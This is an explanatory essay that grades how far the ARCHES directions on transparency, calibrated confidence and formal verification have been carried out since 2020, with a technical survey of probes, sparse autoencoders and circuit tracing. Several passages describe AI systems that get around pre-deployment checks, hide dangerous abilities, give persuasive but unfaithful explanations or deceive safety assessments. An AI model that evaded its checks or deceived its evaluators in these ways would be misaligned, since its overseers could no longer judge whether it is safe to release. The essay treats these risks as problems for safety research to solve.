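# The ARCHES directions on transparency, calibrated confidence and formal verification: what became of them and what credit the report deserves

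## What ARCHES asked for in 2020

Existential safety research aims to keep AI technology from causing human extinction. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) examined 29 research topics, which they called "directions", and described how each might make extinction less likely and how it might do harm. Andrew Critch was then a research scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a group at the University of California, Berkeley. David Krueger was at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. CHAI's announcement, *Andrew Critch and David Krueger publish "AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)"* (2020), is dated 30 May, and the full text of the report is dated 11 June.

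The first three directions concern how one person can understand one AI system. Direction 1, transparency and explainability, is about finding out how a system works inside and why it decides as it does. Direction 2, calibrated confidence reports, is about getting a system to state how sure it is, in numbers that match how often it is right. Direction 3, formal verification, is about proving mathematically that a system has some property. All three are now active research fields, mostly under other names.

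### Audience and aim

Critch and Krueger wrote for AI researchers who already had some interest in existential safety and wanted a technical place to start, and did not try to persuade sceptics. They knew of no technical research agenda that discussed existential risk from AI explicitly and at length, and they suggested three reasons. Computer scientists were not in the habit of writing about the harm their inventions might do. Most of the relevant work also applied to ordinary safety problems, so researchers explained it with ordinary examples. The topic had reached the public as science fiction, which put some academics off.

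In *ARCHES* (2020), Critch and Krueger focused on extinction rather than a wider class of catastrophes because it is fairly concrete and almost everyone agrees that it would be bad. They argued that it is very hard to forecast whether a line of research will raise or lower the risk to society, but that researchers who keep both possibilities in view can still steer their work. Most of the entries therefore contain an analogy from human life, a scenario in which the research helps, some pointers to existing work and a discussion of side effects. On his web page for *ARCHES*, Critch called it "very far from an authoritative or final statement" on how to achieve existential safety.

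### The danger of not knowing what one has built

The report's central concept is prepotence. An AI system is prepotent if its deployment would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, including through farming and industry, and if no group of people could stop or reverse the change, even if they all agreed that they should. Such a system need not match human intelligence. Critch and Krueger compare it to a virus, which can destroy a far more intelligent host by replicating faster than the immune system can respond.

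Alignment usually means that a system behaves in accordance with the values of some person or institution. ARCHES sets a much lower bar for prepotent systems, calling one misaligned if humanity could not survive its deployment. According to ARCHES, prepotent systems would normally be misaligned without special care, because human life depends on a narrow range of temperature, air, water and food, and most large transformations of the planet would push at least one of these out of range. ARCHES leaves open how much care would be enough, since nobody had a rigorous theory from which to work it out.

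Of the ways ARCHES says a development team might come to release such a system, two matter most for Directions 1 to 3. In unrecognised prepotence, the developers do not realise how powerful the system is or will become. In unrecognised misalignment, they know or suspect that it is prepotent but wrongly believe that people will survive it. Developers can make either mistake before release, or afterwards as the deployed system changes. The first mistake also makes the second more likely, because a team that has misjudged a system's power has planned its safety work on false assumptions.

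If developers keep the systems that look harmless in testing and discard the rest, they may end up selecting for systems whose dangerous abilities do not show. A system capable of planning might also learn to get around the checks it must pass before deployment. Critch and Krueger point out that one can describe this pattern without attributing intentions to the machine. Given these risks, the tools from the first three directions have to work on systems whose outward behaviour is a poor guide to what they can do.

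### One human, one system

Critch and Krueger treat the use of AI as people delegating tasks to machines. They sort their directions first by whether one or many human stakeholders delegate to one or many AI systems, and then by which of three human abilities is involved. Comprehension is understanding how a system works and what it will do, instruction is conveying what it should do, and control is keeping or regaining command when the other two fail.

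ARCHES places Directions 1 to 3 under comprehension, in the simplest case of one human and one system. The same group includes Direction 4, on AI tools that help people think through decisions, and Direction 5, on models of what a reasoner with limited computing power can work out.

ARCHES treats safe delegation from one person to one powerful AI system as necessary but not sufficient, so even complete success in directions 1 to 3 would have achieved only part of its plan. Once such delegation is possible, other people will want a share in the system and other firms will copy it, and the interactions among all of them will create new dangers. In an interview with the Future of Life Institute, Critch said the most likely source of existential risk was the side effects of having many competing systems and stakeholders, which industry has no natural incentive to address.

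### Direction 1: transparency and explainability

Most modern AI systems are neural networks. A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into numbers and passes them through many layers of simple arithmetic to produce an output. The output depends on adjustable values called weights, and a large network has billions of them. An automatic training process, not an engineer, sets the weights by adjusting them step by step until the outputs score well on some measure. An engineer can therefore read every number in a finished network without knowing what the numbers do together.

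People also cannot rely on their experience of one another to understand AI systems. Critch and Krueger mention image classifiers that give a wrong answer, often with high confidence, after a change to a single pixel. Such errors show a weakness in the classifier, which fails on unfamiliar inputs, and a weakness in human comprehension, because no human would have expected it to fail there. The directions address the second problem.

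Interpretability is research on making a model's workings or decisions understandable to people. Critch and Krueger use the word to cover both transparency and explainability. Transparency means methods for inspecting a system's inner workings. Explainability means methods for showing the "counterfactual dependencies" of its decisions, or what would have had to be different to change them. If a bank's system refuses a loan, for example, an explanation might show that a higher income would have changed the decision but a different postcode would not.

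In the ARCHES scenario, the people responsible for a powerful system should have enough insight into its inner workings to determine, before release, that it is not both misaligned and prepotent. Inspection beforehand matters all the more because such systems will probably act too fast for people to supervise every step. ARCHES draws a comparison with the records that businesses must keep for the tax authorities. Similar records inside a system might let people detect undesirable patterns in its reasoning before they led to harmful actions.

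ARCHES calls it critical that explanations be faithful, meaning that they reflect the process that actually produced the decision. Their purpose is to inform people and "never to appease or convince them". If developers train a system to produce explanations that people find persuasive, the training rewards it for making its mistakes look right. The developers would in effect be teaching the system to deceive them, which could worsen the dangers that the research should reduce.

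ARCHES warns that successful interpretability research could have a harmful side effect, because better tools for understanding AI could let engineers build far more complex systems than they otherwise would. If the tools then stopped working just as systems approached prepotence, the research would have brought the danger closer without providing the means to detect it.

### Direction 2: calibrated confidence reports

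A system is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches its success rate. In the report's example, a database that assigns a probability of between 89% and 91% to a set of statements is well calibrated if roughly 90% of them are true. Calibration is different from accuracy. A forecaster who gives a 50% chance of rain every day, in a town where it rains every other day, is perfectly calibrated but of little use in deciding whether to carry an umbrella.

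Critch and Krueger illustrate the idea with two people selling investments. Bob promises Alice a 99% chance of doubling her money, but only 65% of his earlier investments with a promised chance above 95% doubled. Charlie makes the same promise with no track record, and Alice learns that he has done almost no research. She has reason to disbelieve Bob because of his record and Charlie because of how he arrived at his number.

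Charlie's case is closer to what ARCHES proposed, which was that developers ask a confidence-reporting system for the probability that a given AI system is aligned or non-prepotent, and have a well-calibrated answer before deployment. Developers cannot establish calibration on that question directly by counting successes, because they cannot release a long series of possibly unsurvivable systems and tally the results. They would have to base their trust in the number on the confidence-reporting system's record on related questions with known answers, or on an understanding of how it produced the number. The proposal also depends on precise definitions of "aligned" and "prepotent", since without them the probability has no clear meaning.

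ARCHES also described a more everyday use, in which a system could act cautiously, shut down or call for human help whenever its confidence in its own decision was low. The report expressed doubt that perfect calibration was achievable, since every system rests on a somewhat mistaken model of the world. It called for research on when calibration is reliable and how a system might allow for its own miscalibration.

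ARCHES warns, much as it does for Direction 1, that confidence methods might speed up AI development and then fail on near-prepotent systems. Here it also gives a possible reason for the failure: calibrated safety reports may be fundamentally harder to produce for a system that can plan to deceive the assessment. ARCHES suggests that transparency tools might catch such a plan, which would make Direction 2 depend on Direction 1 in the cases that matter most.

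### Direction 3: formal verification

Formal verification is mathematical proof, usually checked by computer, that a system meets a precisely stated property, called the specification. Testing shows how a program behaved on the inputs someone tried, whereas a proof can cover every input of a given kind. But a proof covers only what its specification states, and only under its assumptions. A program can provably meet its specification and still do harm if the specification left something out.

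The argument for Direction 3 starts from a question that no one should answer by experiment: "will this system overthrow human society after it is deployed?" Engineers face a milder version of this problem with bridges and rockets, so they test the parts and then use established physics to reason about the whole. If one force stays below 100 newtons and another below 200, the two together stay below 300, and nobody has to load the bridge until it breaks. Setting out such an argument also shows which assumptions would cause the bridge to collapse if they were false. Critch and Krueger expected people concerned about AI risk to want similarly rigorous arguments, alongside experiments, before powerful systems are released.

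ARCHES acknowledged how much was missing from formal verification. A proof is only as trustworthy as the software that checks it and the software that turns the program into machine instructions, so those need scrutiny too. A specification of safety for a whole society might also have to draw on several other directions, including models of how people think and what they believe.

Direction 3 has the most distinctive side effect of the three, which is that once a safety test is public, developers can work on passing it and may fix only the faults it detects. Critch and Krueger liken this to a student model that has seen the exam questions, and cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. For very high-stakes systems, they wanted some verification criteria always kept from the designers and used only in the final deployment decision.

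### A common purpose, and two disclaimers

All three directions should help a team decide whether to deploy a powerful system, by supplying insight into its workings, a trustworthy probability that it is safe, or a proof. This is a far higher standard than technical progress. A tool that helps engineers find bugs in a classifier may be no help in ruling out that a much stronger system is dangerous. Critch and Krueger separated the benefits of research from the benefits of deployment, because a real advance can leave society worse off if it encourages people to release systems they are not ready to manage.

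ARCHES said that many of its directions seemed likely to attract work for reasons entirely unrelated to existential safety. Later that year, Critch wrote in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* that he expected companies to need interpretability for their own product development. Growth in these fields therefore cannot by itself show that ARCHES had any influence, because its authors expected that growth whether or not anyone read the report.

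Critch and Krueger also declined to argue for any priority among the 29 directions. The numbering follows the structure of the report, so listing these three first was not a prediction that they would matter most or advance fastest. The report should not get credit for predicting which directions would succeed, because it did not try to.

The remaining questions are whether ARCHES advanced research on transparency, calibrated confidence and formal verification after 2020 or these fields grew without it, and what credit it therefore deserves.

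## Turning the directions into claims that can be checked

The claim that transparency became mainstream after 2020, which would make Direction 1 a success, is too vague to check. "Transparency" could mean a map of a network's inner computations, a chatbot's account of its own reasoning or a company's published documents, and "mainstream" has no threshold. On one reasonable reading, transparency was already mainstream before ARCHES existed. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), which traces how two groups of researchers came to study the insides of language models, reports that a workshop on the subject began in 2018 and immediately became one of the most popular at the conferences where it met.

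The size of a field is also a poor guide to whether it serves the purpose Critch and Krueger had in mind. Thousands of interpretability papers could appear without a single developer using the results to decide whether to release a system. Evidence can settle a claim only if the claim specifies who does what, with which kind of system, to what standard and from what date. The date is needed so that nobody counts old work as new.

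### A precedent: Richard Ngo's 26 projects

Richard Ngo's *Some conceptual alignment research projects* (2022) is a similar list of 26 pieces of work on AI alignment that he hoped somebody would do, most of them a single paper or blog post. In 2026 another researcher graded the list, checking whether each item now existed and whether it was still worth doing.

The reviewer sorted the projects roughly into done, partly done and not done. Ngo had wanted a list of papers for new research engineers to replicate. The reviewer counted this as done because training courses now serve the same purpose, although they don't match the request exactly. Ngo had also wanted a paper defining terms such as "implicit planning" in the language of machine learning, but the reviewer found only scattered pieces and no standard reference. The reviewer knew of no work on a third item, a formal treatment of models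 that manipulate their own training. Most of the empirical projects were done, and most of the conceptual ones were still open.

Ngo had asked for a post on whether a model's alignment could be measured by how much harmful training it takes to misalign it. Researchers later trained models to misbehave, but as far as the reviewer knew, they did not use the amount of training as a measure of alignment. The reviewer therefore did not count the item as done, even though the work was on the right topic.

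Some of the projects were arguably complete before Ngo wrote the list. One was a mathematical comparison of training an agent by imitation and training it by trial and error on recorded experience. Robotics researchers had already written extensively about this by 2022. Another concerned the incentives of a model that learns both to predict and to act, which a 2020 paper had already explored. A grader who didn't check dates would have counted both as successes for the list.

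The exercise is a limited model because the reviewer wrote it quickly and set no thresholds in advance, so they had to judge each time what counted as "close enough". That matters less for Ngo's list, where most items are a single document that either exists or does not. But the ARCHES directions are open-ended, so a grader who sets the thresholds after seeing the results can reach almost any verdict.

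### Six claims and a grading scale

Two headings in ARCHES suggest how to divide each direction into a method half and an assurance half. Under "Actionability", Critch and Krueger list existing techniques and ways to extend them, so the method half is to build the technique. Under "Scenario-driven motivation", they describe how the research would reduce the risk of extinction, which in all three directions involves a decision to deploy a powerful system. The assurance half is therefore to use the technique to decide whether such a system is safe to deploy.

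ARCHES contains no pass marks, so a grader has to supply them. The following set keeps as close as possible to its wording.

| Claim | Delivered | Partly delivered | Not delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency, method: people can inspect a network's inner workings and find out what its decisions depend on. | This works on the most capable models, and experiments on the network confirm the findings. | This works on small models, or on a few behaviours of large ones. | The findings look plausible but fail when researchers test them. |
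| Transparency, assurance: developers inspect a powerful system before release and determine that it is not both misaligned and prepotent. | Inspection can rule out the danger, and release depends on the result. | Inspection supplies some evidence for a release decision but cannot rule out the danger. | Inspection plays no part in release decisions. |
| Confidence, method: systems state a confidence that roughly matches their success rate. | The match holds on unfamiliar kinds of question too. | The match holds only on questions like those in training. | Stated confidence is a poor guide even on familiar questions. |
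| Confidence, assurance: before release, developers have a well-calibrated probability that a powerful system is aligned or not prepotent. | Developers have this probability and good grounds to trust it. | Developers have calibrated probabilities for narrower risks. | No calibrated probability informs a release. |
| Verification, method: researchers can prove useful properties of neural networks. | Proofs cover networks of the size that people deploy. | Proofs cover smaller networks, or only narrow properties. | Proofs cover only toy examples. |
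| Verification, assurance: a formal argument about a powerful system's effects on society informs its release. | The argument covers the whole system and states its assumptions. | Proofs cover some components or some narrow risks. | Release rests on testing and informal judgement. |

The assurance claims should be graded because they are the reason the directions appear in a report about extinction. One objection is that separating them from the method claims rigs the result, since the method claims are within reach of ordinary research and the assurance claims are close to impossible. But dropping the assurance claims would mean grading a much less ambitious document. For the same reason, the six grades should not be averaged. If all three method claims succeeded and all three assurance claims failed, the programme would not be half complete, because the techniques would not yet have served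 their stated purpose.

A better objection is that the need for assurance may not have arisen yet. Critch and Krueger wrote that the AI systems of 2020 were too limited to pose existential risks, and perhaps no developer has since released a system that might be prepotent. A grade of "not delivered" on assurance therefore needs a note on whether developers had reason to think their systems might be dangerous on that scale. If they did, and released them without the evidence ARCHES called for, the grade describes a real failure.

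The grade "partly delivered" can mean anything from a single demonstration to a technique in daily use with known gaps, so it is of little use unless the grader also records what is missing.

### Four narrower requests

Some of ARCHES's requests are specific enough to grade separately. The clearest is the request for faithful explanations. ARCHES discusses a 2016 system that described its image classifications in ordinary language, but these descriptions were after-the-fact "rationalizations" that did not always match how the system had reached its answer. The request is met if tests show that a system's explanations reliably identify what caused its decisions, and partly met if this holds only for some tasks or some of the time. Fluent explanations that nobody has tested against the underlying process do not count, however helpful users find them.

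ARCHES also suggested that measures of transparency might serve as training objectives, so that a system would become easier to understand as it learned. It proposed studying which features of an explanation people instinctively prefer and which improve their judgement, and building such features into the objective. But a system trained on the features people prefer could learn to give explanations that merely persuade, which ARCHES warned against. To fulfil this proposal, researchers must therefore raise a transparency score through training, and show both that people understand the trained system better and that the score still tracks how the system actually works once it has become a target.

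Third, Critch and Krueger asked for systems that allow for their own miscalibration, which they called "meta calibration". As an example of the danger, they cite a 2017 paper by Carey in which an agent with mistaken starting assumptions misjudges when to let a person switch it off. The request is met if a system can detect when its usual confidence does not apply, and responds by deferring or acting more cautiously. A paper that measures miscalibration afterwards meets only part of the request.

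The last of these requests is for verification criteria that designers of very high-stakes systems do not see. It is fully met only if the criteria are kept secret and used in the final decision on deployment. Ordinary hidden test questions partly serve this purpose, because they also reveal whether developers have merely learned to pass the known tests, but they do not meet the request as written, which concerned formal specifications.

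### Matching old names to new ones

Few later researchers use the headings in ARCHES, so a search for "calibrated confidence reports" would miss most of the relevant work. Searching for everything about AI honesty would return a lot of work unrelated to calibration. It makes sense to judge work by whether it produces what the claim describes, whatever its label.

| Heading in ARCHES | Later name | What counts | What does not |
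|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Mechanistic interpretability | Findings about how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour | Tests of outputs alone |
| Calibrated confidence | Uncertainty estimation | A confidence figure that one can compare with a success rate | A score with no link to the chance of being right |
| Calibrated confidence | Hallucination research | Tests of whether a model signals doubt when it is wrong | A mere fall in the number of false statements |
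| Calibrated confidence | Honesty research | Tests of whether a model overstates what it knows | Tests of sincerity alone, since a sincere model can be overconfident |
| Formal verification | Robustness certification | Proof that no change to an input within a stated limit can alter the output (method only) | Attacks that simply fail to find such a change |
| Formal verification | "Guaranteed safe AI" | A working system with a proof about its effects (assurance) | A proposal for such a system |

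Researchers themselves link formal verification to "guaranteed safe AI". *Expert Survey* (2025), which covers research priorities in AI reliability and security, groups both under theoretical foundations and provable safety. That category also includes decision theory and control theory, so counting everything in it towards Direction 3 would be wrong.

Assurance work can be especially hard to recognise by name. *Safety Cases* (2024) concerns how developers might justify a conclusion that an advanced system is safe. One of the arguments in it, which Christiano and colleagues proposed in 2018, has three steps:

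1. The developers can determine what the system "believes".
2. The system believes that its actions will not lead to bad outcomes.
3. The system is well enough informed and calibrated for people to rely on that belief.

The first step requires something like transparency and the last requires calibration, so the argument combines the assurance halves of Directions 1 and 2, though it uses neither heading. It predates ARCHES by two years. It would count as delivering on those directions only if developers could carry out the steps on a real system.

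Hallucination research can be matched to Direction 2 too loosely. Suppose a model answers 60 out of 100 questions correctly and assigns 60% confidence to each answer. After retraining, it answers 80 correctly but assigns 99% confidence to each. It makes half as many false statements, so a paper on hallucination could fairly report a large improvement. But the gap between confidence and accuracy has grown from zero to 19 percentage points, and users can no longer rely on the stated confidence to tell them when to check. This shouldn't count as progress on Direction 2, because accuracy improved while calibration got worse.

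Definitions of mechanistic interpretability provide an example of a match that is too strict. Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four uses of the term. The loosest covers all interpretability research, at least on language models, and another covers whatever comes out of one particular community. Of the two technical uses, one covers any study of a model's internals and the other is limited to studies that identify causal mechanisms there. Some researchers would go further and require a complete causal account from input to output.

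The last standard, a complete account, would exclude the discovery of induction heads, one of the best-known results in the field. Induction heads are components that help a language model continue a repeating sequence, for example by predicting "B" after "ABABA". The discovery does not explain how the model recognises the repeating pattern. It still clearly meets Critch and Krueger's request for methods of inspecting a system's inner workings. A complete account may well be necessary for assurance, but the method claim does not require one.

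A grader must apply the same rule to work from before and after 2020. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that much earlier research now looks like part of the field's history, including studies of neural networks from 1986 and 1991. A definition broad enough to include more work from 2024 also includes this older work. Using the broad definition for the later period and a narrow one for the earlier period would create a false appearance of growth.

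### The baseline in mid-2020

All three directions started from existing research, as Critch and Krueger's citations show. Under Direction 1 they cite visualisation tools from 2015 and 2017 and a 2016 method for explaining individual decisions. The oldest work on explainable AI that they mention there is from 2004. Under Direction 2 they list seven papers on better calibration, all from 2017 or 2018, and others on representing a model's uncertainty. Under Direction 3 they cite methods from 2017 and 2018 for proving facts about neural networks, and verified programming tools from 2014 and 2018. They also cite Certigrad, a 2017 training system that came with machine-checked proofs and performed comparably to TensorFlow, Google's standard training software.

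The works cited under the three directions all date from 2018 or earlier, although other parts of ARCHES cite research from 2019. Critch and Krueger apologised in advance for how incomplete their overviews were. Anyone who used their citations as the baseline would therefore count up to two years of earlier work as having come after ARCHES.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), a research agenda that ARCHES's second author helped to write, is a better record of how far the techniques had got. It describes neural networks as mostly black boxes, but cites preliminary work on visualising and translating what goes on inside them as reason for optimism. It reports that the available calibration methods could not reliably handle unfamiliar situations. Researchers had moved from verifying networks of the size used to recognise handwritten digits to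 verifying ones with over a million adjustable values.

On the scale above, all three method claims were already partly delivered in 2018, but the assurance claims were not. Leike and colleagues described producing evidence that could convince an outsider to trust a system as "an ambitious goal". A grade of "partly delivered" on method today would therefore be the same as the grade before ARCHES, though methods could have advanced a lot within it. Judging that advance requires comparing the size of the systems and the difficulty of the properties at each date.

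Interpretability research was also well organised in several places by 2020. *Distill*, an online publication founded in 2017, published work arguing that neural networks contain features people can understand. In March 2020, shortly before ARCHES came out, OpenAI researchers began a series there called "Circuits", which aimed to explain networks as understandable features joined by understandable algorithms. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, Chris Olah, one of those researchers, coined the term "mechanistic interpretability", which first appeared publicly in that series. Barez and colleagues consider this early work the foundation of the modern field.

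Language researchers, who had their own community, had published studies of what neural networks learn about grammar since at least 2016. In 2018 they held the first BlackboxNLP workshop, which quickly became popular. Its parent body, the Association for Computational Linguistics, gave interpretability its own track at its main conference in July 2020. This was a few weeks after ARCHES, but organisers settle their tracks many months ahead. The subject had therefore moved from a new workshop to a regular place on the main programme in two years without any help from ARCHES.

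The United States government also funded research through the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which devised its Explainable Artificial Intelligence programme in 2015. Gunning (2016) presented the programme to possible applicants in August 2016 in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. According to XAITK, a website about the programme and its tools, several teams from universities and industry carried out the research from 2017 to 2021. They worked on models that are easier to explain and on the psychology of explanation, and tested the results on data analysis and autonomous systems.

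In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Program*, Gunning and Aha describe the programme's aim as AI systems that end users can understand and trust to the right degree. Such systems would help an analyst decide whether to believe their advice, whereas the assurance half of Direction 1 concerns a developer's decision about whether a system should exist outside the laboratory. The programme belongs in the baseline for method and explanations, but it does not show that anyone had begun work on the assurance claim.

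### The same items in earlier agendas

Published agendas had recommended much of this research before ARCHES did. The earliest of the three most relevant here is *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), which first appeared in a magazine in 2015 and accompanied an open letter with more than 8,000 signatures. "Verification" is a heading in both its short-term and its long-term priorities, and the article cites work on verifying neural networks from as early as 2006. Critch and Krueger acknowledge the connection and present Direction 3 as one approach to verification. Transparency and calibration do not have their own headings in the article.

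Russell and colleagues also gave an example of a badly chosen specification. A robot vacuum cleaner whose task is to clean up as much dirt as possible can meet the requirement perfectly by repeatedly emptying its container on the floor and cleaning up the same dirt.

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) give calibration a larger place in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Some of them had seen speech-recognition systems fail on noisy recordings while remaining highly confident in their transcriptions. They proposed an experiment in which a system trained on a standard set of recordings would have to give well-calibrated results on noisy and accented speech, even if its transcriptions were poor. They also wanted systems to act conservatively or ask for human help when performing badly, a use of confidence that reappears in Direction 2. They give transparency one line in their list of related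 problems. They mention the successful verification of an aircraft collision-avoidance system, but add that formal verification was often not feasible for modern machine learning.

The 2018 agenda by Leike and colleagues is the closest to ARCHES. It covers calibration, interpretability and formal verification, and presents the last two as ways to establish whether an agent is aligned enough to trust. For this purpose it proposes "safety certificates", which might consist of evidence from interpretability, a machine-checkable proof, or a score on a secret test suite held by a third party. The secret test suite closely resembles the withheld tests in Direction 3. The agenda also cites work from 2018 on training models to be more interpretable, so research of this kind, too, was under way before Critch and Krueger asked for it.

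Critch and Krueger discuss all three agendas near the end of ARCHES and note that none directly addresses existential risk. Their main addition was to connect techniques that others had already recommended to a decision about whether people could survive the release of a particular system.

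## Grading transparency: can people inspect what a model computes?

In 2020 researchers mainly used visualisation, local approximation and probes to find out what a trained neural network does with its input. The grade for the method half of Direction 1 depends on how far they have progressed beyond these methods since.

### The tools of 2020

Each layer of a neural network consists of simple units called neurons. For each input, every neuron produces a number called its activation. Feature visualisation shows what raises a particular neuron's activation, for example by searching for an image that maximises it. It worked well on networks that classify images. According to Barez and colleagues, Zeiler and Fergus found in 2014 that early layers detected edges and deeper layers responded to increasingly complex patterns. But early work of this kind was largely manual, with researchers examining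 neurons one at a time and describing what they saw.

Critch and Krueger cite a 2016 method called local approximation as a way to explain individual decisions. The researcher makes many small changes to an input, records how the output changes, and fits a simple rule to the results. For a refused loan, the rule might show that income mattered most. The rule describes what the decision depends on only for inputs close to the original, and it doesn't show how the model computes its output.

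A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's activations. To find out whether a language model represents the tense of a sentence, they run thousands of labelled sentences through the model, record the activations at one layer, and train the probe to predict the label from them. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, that layer contains information about tense, but the model may not use it. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) note in *Unboxing the Black Box* that probing existed long before mechanistic interpretability, although researchers now often count it as part of that field.

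### Why single neurons mix concepts

Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, which Kowalska and Kwaśnicka attribute to a network having more concepts to represent than it has neurons. Examining neurons one at a time is therefore not enough to show what a model computes.

A network with two neurons can represent three concepts, such as French text, legal language and computer code, by giving each its own combination of activations. French could be (1, 0), legal language (−0.5, 0.87) and code (−0.5, −0.87). Plotted on a graph, these are three arrows of equal length, 120 degrees apart. All three concepts change the first neuron, and an activation of −0.5 there fits legal language and code equally well. The two activations together still identify the concept, provided that only one is present. Most concepts are absent from most passages of text, so a network can represent many more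 concepts than it has neurons before the overlaps cause much trouble.

Researchers call this packing superposition. It is a hypothesis about real networks, and Barez and colleagues report that it holds in some settings and fails in others. If it is right, it makes more sense to look inside a network for a direction, meaning a particular combination of activations, than for a single neuron.

### Sparse autoencoders

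A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to undo this mixing. It represents each set of activations as a combination of a few directions from a list called a dictionary, which is usually several times longer than the list of activations. The directions are called features, and researchers hope each one will match a single concept.

Training adjusts the autoencoder to reduce a number called the loss, which in the standard version has two parts:

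loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + |z₃| + …)

Here h is the original activations and ĥ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of them, so the first part measures the reconstruction error. The values z₁, z₂ and so on are the feature strengths. The second part is the sparsity penalty, which grows when more features are active or when they are stronger, and λ sets the penalty's weight.

In the earlier two-neuron example, suppose the activations are (2, 0), λ is 0.1, and the dictionary already contains the three directions for French, legal language and code.

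| Strengths of French, legal, code | Reconstruction | Error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | (0, 0) | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 3, 1, 1 | (2, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2, 0, 0 | (2, 0) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1.95, 0, 0 | (1.95, 0) | 0.0025 | 0.195 | 0.1975 |

The second and third descriptions both reproduce the activations perfectly, but the one that uses French alone has a lower penalty and is easier for a person to read. The last description has a slightly lower loss still, because understating every strength reduces the penalty. Newer versions avoid this flaw, for example by keeping a fixed number of the strongest features and setting the rest to zero. Real training is harder than this example because the autoencoder also has to learn the dictionary from a very large number of activations.

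The features come without names, so a language model usually reads passages that strongly activate a feature and proposes a description, such as "Python code that reads files". Another model then uses the description to predict where the feature will be active in new text, and researchers compare the prediction with the real activations. This removed much of the manual work that had limited feature visualisation. Barez and colleagues report that by mid-2024 researchers were extracting features from models with billions of weights.

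The features are less reliable than their labels suggest. In a poorly tuned autoencoder, 10% to 50% of the dictionary's features may almost never activate. A general feature can also fail to activate where a more specific one does. For instance, a feature for "words that start with S" may stay inactive on "short" because the dictionary has a separate feature for that word. Anyone using the general feature as a detector would miss such cases without knowing it.

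A more basic problem is that the dictionary depends partly on chance. If researchers train the same autoencoder twice on the same data with different random starting values, often fewer than half of the features match, though common and clear-cut ones tend to recur. A dictionary is therefore one of several workable descriptions of the activations, and researchers cannot assume that it lists the concepts the network uses.

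### Do the features beat a simple probe?

Researchers mostly judged autoencoders by reconstruction error, which does not show whether the features are useful. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested autoencoders on the practical task of detecting whether a given concept is present in a model's activations. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising whether a headline had run on a front page or whether one sentence logically followed from another. Their main experiments used Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model with about nine billion weights.

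For each task, they trained some probes directly on the activations and others on a small selection of autoencoder features. They expected the features to help most in difficult conditions, because a probe that starts from meaningful concepts should need less data and be less affected by misleading data. So they cut the training examples to as few as two, made one answer much rarer than the other, or gave up to half of the examples the wrong label. For eight tasks, they also tested the probes on examples that differed from the training data, such as examples in another language.

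Kantamneni and colleagues simulated a practitioner who picks a method using only the data available beforehand, which kept them from trying many autoencoders and reporting whichever did best on the final test. They then compared the results with and without autoencoder probes among the options. Under ordinary conditions, the practitioner would have picked an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including these probes lowered the average score slightly. With scarce or lopsided data, including them brought no meaningful gain. This selection method doesn't work for mislabelled data, so there they compared an autoencoder probe directly with a standard one and again found no advantage. On the changed examples, the autoencoder probes often did worse.

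One of the changed tasks was to detect the phrase "living room". The eight features that best separated the training sentences included one for mentions of living rooms and another for objects and materials from scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant feature raised the score by 0.024, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The readable labels helped the researchers see what had gone wrong. But when they used autoencoders to find misleading patterns and labelling errors in the datasets, they could get similar results with simpler methods.

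This is strong evidence against using autoencoders to detect concepts that researchers can already specify and label. It is weaker evidence against using them for discovery, since a probe needs labelled examples and cannot find a concept nobody has thought of. Discovery matters a great deal for ARCHES, because a team cannot label a danger it has not recognised. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend autoencoders for exploration and probes for known targets. But an unstable dictionary does most harm in exploration, because the researcher has no known answer to check it against.

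### From features to circuits

Features describe what is present at one point in a network, but not how the network computed it. To explain the computation, researchers look for circuits, groups of connected parts that together produce a behaviour.

Most modern language models are transformers, which process text in small pieces called tokens. Each layer of a transformer has an attention component, which carries information from one token to another, and a block of neurons called an MLP, which transforms the information at each token. A transcoder is a readable substitute for an MLP. It takes the same input and predicts the MLP's output, using only a few features at a time. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs the activations it receives, so it doesn't describe how the MLP turns input into output.

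In 2025 Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic used an extended version, in which a feature can contribute to its own layer and every later one, to trace circuits for individual prompts. Barez and colleagues describe the method, which works roughly as follows:

1. The researchers train transcoders for all the layers and put them in place of the MLPs. The result is called a replacement model.
2. They run a prompt through the original model, record where its attention components carried information, and fix the replacement model to do the same.
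3. They add a correction at each layer for whatever the transcoders got wrong, so that the replacement model exactly matches the original on that prompt.
4. They calculate how much each active feature contributed to each later feature and to the output. With attention fixed, the contributions simply add up.
5. They remove the minor contributions and draw the rest as a graph, which a person can read from the prompt to the answer.

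The corrections guarantee the exact match, so agreement without them is a better measure of how much the transcoders have captured. On an 18-layer model, small by current standards, the uncorrected replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on only about half of the prompts. The rest of the original computation is in the corrections, which nobody has explained. The graphs also take the attention patterns as given, so they cannot show why the model carried information from one token and not another.

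The method needs much more computation as models gain layers, because each layer's features need a separate connection to the output of that layer and of every later one. An 18-layer model needs 171 of these connections and a 36-layer model needs 666, so doubling the depth nearly quadruples the number. Training the transcoders for Gemma-2-9B took about 3,844 hours of computing time on H100s, which are powerful AI chips. Researchers can reuse the transcoders for many prompts, but Barez and colleagues found few applications of the method so far and consider it impractical for the largest models.

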